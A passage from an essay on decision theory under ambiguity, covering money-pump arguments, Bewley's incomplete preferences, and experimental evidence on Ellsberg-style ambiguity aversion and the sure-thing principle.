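1. A dealer offers her the Blue ticket for both. She has no preference, because Blue is worth anything from 0 to 66.7 and what she holds is worth 34.3. She swaps.
2. The dealer offers her the Red ticket for the Blue one. She has no preference here either, and she swaps again.

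She now has her Red ticket back but has lost a dollar. If she keeps accepting such offers, the dealer can repeat the cycle. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson used such sequences to argue for completeness.

However, she could refuse either swap without acting against any preference, unlike someone with circular preferences, who strictly prefers each swap. Bewley's default blocks the exploitation at the first step, but it also makes her miss Elga's $5. She avoids both losses if she treats the offers as one problem and never completes a sequence of choices that she knows is worse than another she could have made.

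Elga's objection to plans applies here too, since past offers don't change what B or the Red ticket will pay. But it has less force against her than against someone with complete preferences, because when B is offered she has no preference between taking and refusing it, so she can follow her plan without acting against a preference. The maxmin chooser who planned to bet on blue would have to do so while preferring red. Bewley's theory also keeps the sure-thing principle, so news about yellow never reverses a preference, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein explicitly exclude the theory from their criticism.

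### Suspicion in the laboratory

If the usual Ellsberg choices are a mistake, they are a common one, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute it to a habit that is useful elsewhere. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet often knows more than the person who takes it, or can influence the odds. Caution about unknown odds therefore makes sense when buying a used car, and people may carry it over to an urn that nobody has tampered with. Binmore similarly holds that ambiguity aversion shrinks when the experiment leaves no room for manipulation.

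Ken Binmore, Lisa Stewart and Alex Voorhoeve measured the strength of the effect in 2012. They varied the known proportion of red until a participant was indifferent between a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds. The rival theories predict different switching points for the two Ellsberg choices.

| How the person values tickets | Share of red at which Red = Blue | Share of red at which Not red = Not blue |
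|---|---|---|
| Blue and yellow equally likely | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Hurwicz rule, α = 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Maxmin, every mix possible | 0 | 0.50 |

Anyone who satisfies the sure-thing principle must switch at the same share in both comparisons. Treating the unknown colours as equally likely predicted choices much better than the alternatives, although Binmore and his co-authors had expected other principles to do well. Ambiguity aversion was only a secondary effect. Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin (2013) also found that more participants were neutral to ambiguity than averse to it, and that discussion with others tended to move people towards neutrality. Dale Stahl (2014) found that attitudes varied too much for any single type of person to represent the participants, and that only a minority were clearly averse to ambiguity.

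These experiments support Binmore's view that the effect is weaker than its fame suggests. They don't isolate suspicion as the cause, because they differ from earlier ones in other ways. Stefan Trautmann, Ferdinand Vieider and Peter Wakker (2008) came closer to isolating it by using two films as prizes. The experimenters did not know which film a participant preferred, so they could not have rigged the bet against her or judged whether she had won. Ambiguity aversion disappeared, but this result is as consistent with a fear of looking foolish, the cause the researchers had in mind, as with a fear of being cheated.

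A later experiment by Brian Jabarian and Simon Lazarus counts against suspicion as the whole explanation. They offered 708 Americans a bet on two balls from an urn with an unknown mix of two colours, with the first ball going back before the second draw. A participant won if the colours matched. If *q* is the share of one colour, the chance of winning is

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = ½ + 2(*q* − ½)².

The chance of winning the bet on the unknown urn is at least one half whatever the urn contains, and it is 58 per cent if the urn is split 70 to 30. Yet 55 per cent of participants preferred a bet with a known chance of winning that was always lower. Jabarian and Lazarus report that misunderstanding was not the main reason. A maxmin chooser who worked out the chances would not do this, so these participants were not following the theory that people often use to explain Ellsberg's experiment.

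Ambiguity aversion also depends on the kind of bet. Martin Kocher, Amrei Lahno and Stefan Trautmann (2018) tested more than 500 participants and found that it was typical for gains of moderate likelihood, as in Ellsberg's urn, but not for unlikely gains or for losses.

### Multiplying probabilities

Yoram Halevy's 2007 experiment suggests that some of the aversion is related to how people combine probabilities. Its 142 participants each priced bets on four urns of ten balls. The first urn had five red and five black balls, and the second had an unknown mix. For the third, a ticket drawn at random set the number of red balls anywhere from 0 to 10, and for the fourth, a ticket made the balls either all red or all black. The chance of drawing either colour was one half in every urn except the second, so a person who multiplies and adds probabilities correctly should give the other three the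 same price.

According to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 84 per cent of participants failed to price the three urns consistently, and 80 per cent showed ambiguity aversion. Of those who priced the urns consistently, 96 per cent were indifferent to ambiguity, whereas 95 per cent of the others were averse to it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein conclude that people who understand probability well enough can tell when their cautious habits don't apply.

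The correlation doesn't establish this. A person might dislike any bet that resolves in two stages and see a bet on the unknown urn as one, in which case the same taste would explain both results. Mohammed Abdellaoui, Peter Klibanoff and Lætitia Placido (2015) also found a much weaker link than Halevy did, so some people may be able to calculate the odds of a two-stage bet and still dislike unknown odds.

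### Whether people accept the axiom once someone explains it

Al-Najjar and Weinstein borrow a test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler, under which a choice is rational for a person if she does not regret it after someone explains the analysis to her. By that test, experiments in which people reconsider their choices are direct evidence about whether those choices are rational.

In a classic 1974 experiment, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 students the problems of Allais and Ellsberg. Students who had violated Savage's axiom then read an argument for it, and those who had obeyed it read an argument against it. When they chose again, few changed their minds, and most still violated the axiom.

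Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) first asked people which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with money at stake, and then had them choose between lotteries with known odds. Many people wanted to follow the standard axioms, and when their choices broke one they had endorsed, they often revised the choices to fit. Slovic and Tversky, who found otherwise, had their students choose first, and the students may have wanted to defend their choices.

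Neither result settles whether rationality requires the axiom. Lindley compared experiments of this kind to asking people for the sum of 2 and 2 and announcing their average, 4.31, as the answer. The comparison works only if the axiom is as secure as arithmetic. If the axiom is justified instead by what people accept after reflection, then people who understand the argument and still reject the axiom are evidence against it, although one would have to check that they have understood.

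Experiments on choice over time have the same limit. *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants chose from a version of Ellsberg's urn before and after a signal. Most ambiguity-neutral participants satisfied both principles. Most ambiguity-averse participants followed consequentialism, considering only what could still happen, and so departed from their original choices. Adam Dominiak, Peter Duersch and Jean-Philippe Lefort had also found consequentialism more common than dynamic consistency in 2012. Ambiguity-averse people therefore tend to behave more like the woman who switches to red than like Hanany and Klibanoff's planner, but this does not show that they would defend switching. Slovic and Tversky's students read arguments about single choices, and nobody showed them that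 the same preferences could lead them to pay a dollar for a ticket they could have had for free.
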